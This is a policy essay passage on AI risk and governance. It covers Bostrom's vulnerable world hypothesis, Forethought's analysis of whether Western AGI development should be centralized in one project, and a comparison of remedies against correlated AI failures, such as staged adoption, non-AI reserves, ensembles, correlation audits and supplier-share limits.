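Independent decision-makers are dangerous if any one of them can destroy civilization. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world can't reliably solve problems that require states to cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

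Nuclear weapons illustrate the danger of dispersing AI. They need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could have built one from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. In that world, millions of peaceful residents could not have protected their city from a single person who wanted to destroy it.

If 100 independent AI developers each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would cause one. The same calculation favors keeping 100 variants so that at least one might survive an unforeseen shock. Many independent attempts therefore protect a society when it needs only one success, but endanger it when a single failure would be disastrous. Crops, hospitals and scientific theories mostly belong in the first category, and engineered diseases in the second. An AI developer could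 belong in either, depending on how much harm its system can do.

Reducing the number of developers helps most when there are few of them. In the example, going from ten developers to five would lower the risk from about 10% to 5%. Bostrom suggests that once a destructive technology is available to everyone, halving the number of people who want to misuse it might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is uncertain by several powers of ten.

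People could cause a disaster without malice. Bostrom considers an action that would save each person who took it a fraction of their annual income, but would devastate civilization if half the world took it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% might tempt half of humanity. In such cases, one actor's caution does almost nothing to prevent the disaster, which is a serious objection to slowing down alone.

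Bostrom's general remedy is far more effective policing, backed by global governance. In one scenario, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI watches for preparations for mass destruction. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's output. But he acknowledges that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology captured it, the government might never permit the experiments that could show people a better way. Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true and doesn't judge whether the remedy would be worth its dangers.

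Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis supports central control of a few extremely dangerous capabilities, but it gives no reason to put farming or lending under one optimizer, because a bad farm or bank cannot destroy civilization by itself. Bostrom also recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Under that rule, a government might restrict AI that designs diseases while encouraging AI that detects outbreaks.

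### One AGI project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organization Forethought, examines a proposal to centralize Western AGI development in one project. It uses "Western" to mean mostly American. The government could do this by merging the existing projects or closing all but the leading one.

It is uncertain how combining Western AI development in a single project would affect racing. It would end the competition between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation could also restrain separate companies, which have some reason to expose one another's mistakes and publish safety research. Pooling computers might give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and bureaucracy might slow the American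 one.

The effect of centralization on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would be a more tempting target. If it became large enough, its many buildings and employees could give thieves more ways in than several smaller projects would.

Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public and would be closer to the government. Its founders could add checks and balances, but later leaders could remove these more easily than they could remove a competitor.

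Forethought concludes that the overall effect is "very unclear", but its best guess is that centralizing would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power. It lists several ways it could be wrong, including that it may be impossible to secure several projects or regulate the race between them. Forethought also puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI at under 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. A reader who thinks the chance is 50% could accept most of the analysis and still prefer one project, if that project would be more careful.

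The analysis focuses much more on power than on shared mistakes. Models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, so keeping several projects might disperse power without making errors much more varied. One of Forethought's compromises has the same limitation, since a central project would do only the basic training and safety testing, then share its models with many private companies. People could choose among suppliers, but all of the suppliers would inherit any flaw in the basic model.

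The quality of the arrangement may matter more than the number of projects. Forethought expects good and bad versions of either plan to differ more than the two plans differ from each other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise finds neither concentrated nor widespread access automatically safe, and emphasizes accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. Forethought's later note, *AGI and World Government*, considers whether the first AGI project could turn into a world government. It therefore favors a project run by several democratic countries under a temporary agreement with a fixed end date. Like a reserve, an end date would preserve an option, provided that the project's leaders could not simply extend it.

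### Comparing the remedies

Many ways of protecting variety are less drastic than stopping AI or breaking up its developers. The table compares six of them.

| Remedy | What it preserves | What it costs | Does it slow AI? | Does it need more decision-makers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged adoption | Time to find a flaw while few people depend on the system | Later benefits | Yes | No |
| Working non-AI reserves | A method without the AI's flaws | Some output in ordinary years, plus training | Not necessarily | No |
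| Ensembles | Information from several models | The expense of running them all | No | No |
| Audits of correlation between models | Knowledge of which models fail together | Testing and access to data | No | No |
| Limits on supplier share | Alternative suppliers | Worse or more expensive systems for some users | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Local policy trials | Other policies, and places to compare | Delay for places that would have benefited | Yes | No, if one government runs them |

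Reserves, ensembles and audits do not require a general slowdown or decentralization. A central planner could use all three, much as Operation Warp Speed backed several vaccine technologies while moving quickly.

Chin and colleagues suggest adopting an AI system in stages and treating it like an employee. An organization would give it more responsibility in small, reversible steps, and demote it once it did worse than what it replaced. Each step has to include enough cases to reveal a flaw. If a fault affects one case in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 cases has only about a 10% chance of including one, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 cases. The damage from German spruce took most of a century to appear, so no practical trial would have revealed it.

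Local policy trials have the same limitation, and China's were also biased toward richer places. A government can leave some places on the old policy after a trial ends, which would let it keep comparing the two policies and keep the old one in use in case the new one fails.

Organizations have a reason to pay for ensembles because they often improve accuracy in ordinary conditions. But everyone who uses the same ensemble shares its remaining mistakes, so an ensemble can't replace a reserve.

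An audit can show whether using different models would help. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of 2,000 test cases. If their errors are independent, both should fail on about five cases, and if their errors are identical, both will fail on 100. Results between these extremes are harder to interpret, since some cases are difficult for every model. Auditors also learn little about a crisis from ordinary test cases, so they could add deliberately misleading information, like the false comments that moved the simulated market in Ross and colleagues' experiment. They would then need authority to make someone act on the results.

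Limits on each supplier's market share protect customers from one company's bankruptcy, outage or abuse of power, but protect them much less from errors that suppliers share. The formula for the effective number of independent parts gives about 1.2 for three equal suppliers whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, and about 1.9 if the correlation is 0.3. A regulator that measured only market share would count three suppliers in both cases.

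Chin and colleagues propose obligations that grow with a company's importance, modeled on the rules for the world's largest banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators sort those banks into five levels and require more capital at each higher level. They keep the top level empty to deter banks from growing into it. A similar rule for AI would make concentration more expensive without forbidding it. Chin and colleagues also propose giving new companies money and infrastructure to help them enter the market.

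Non-AI reserves are the best protection when every available model has the same flaw, but competition is likely to eliminate them. A hospital that keeps its doctors practiced at working without AI pays the full cost, while other hospitals can borrow those doctors in a crisis, so each hospital may wait for another to pay. Governments could require such reserves, as they require car insurance, or pay for them directly. They would also have to test them regularly, for example by having staff work without AI for a day, to make sure the reserves would work when needed.
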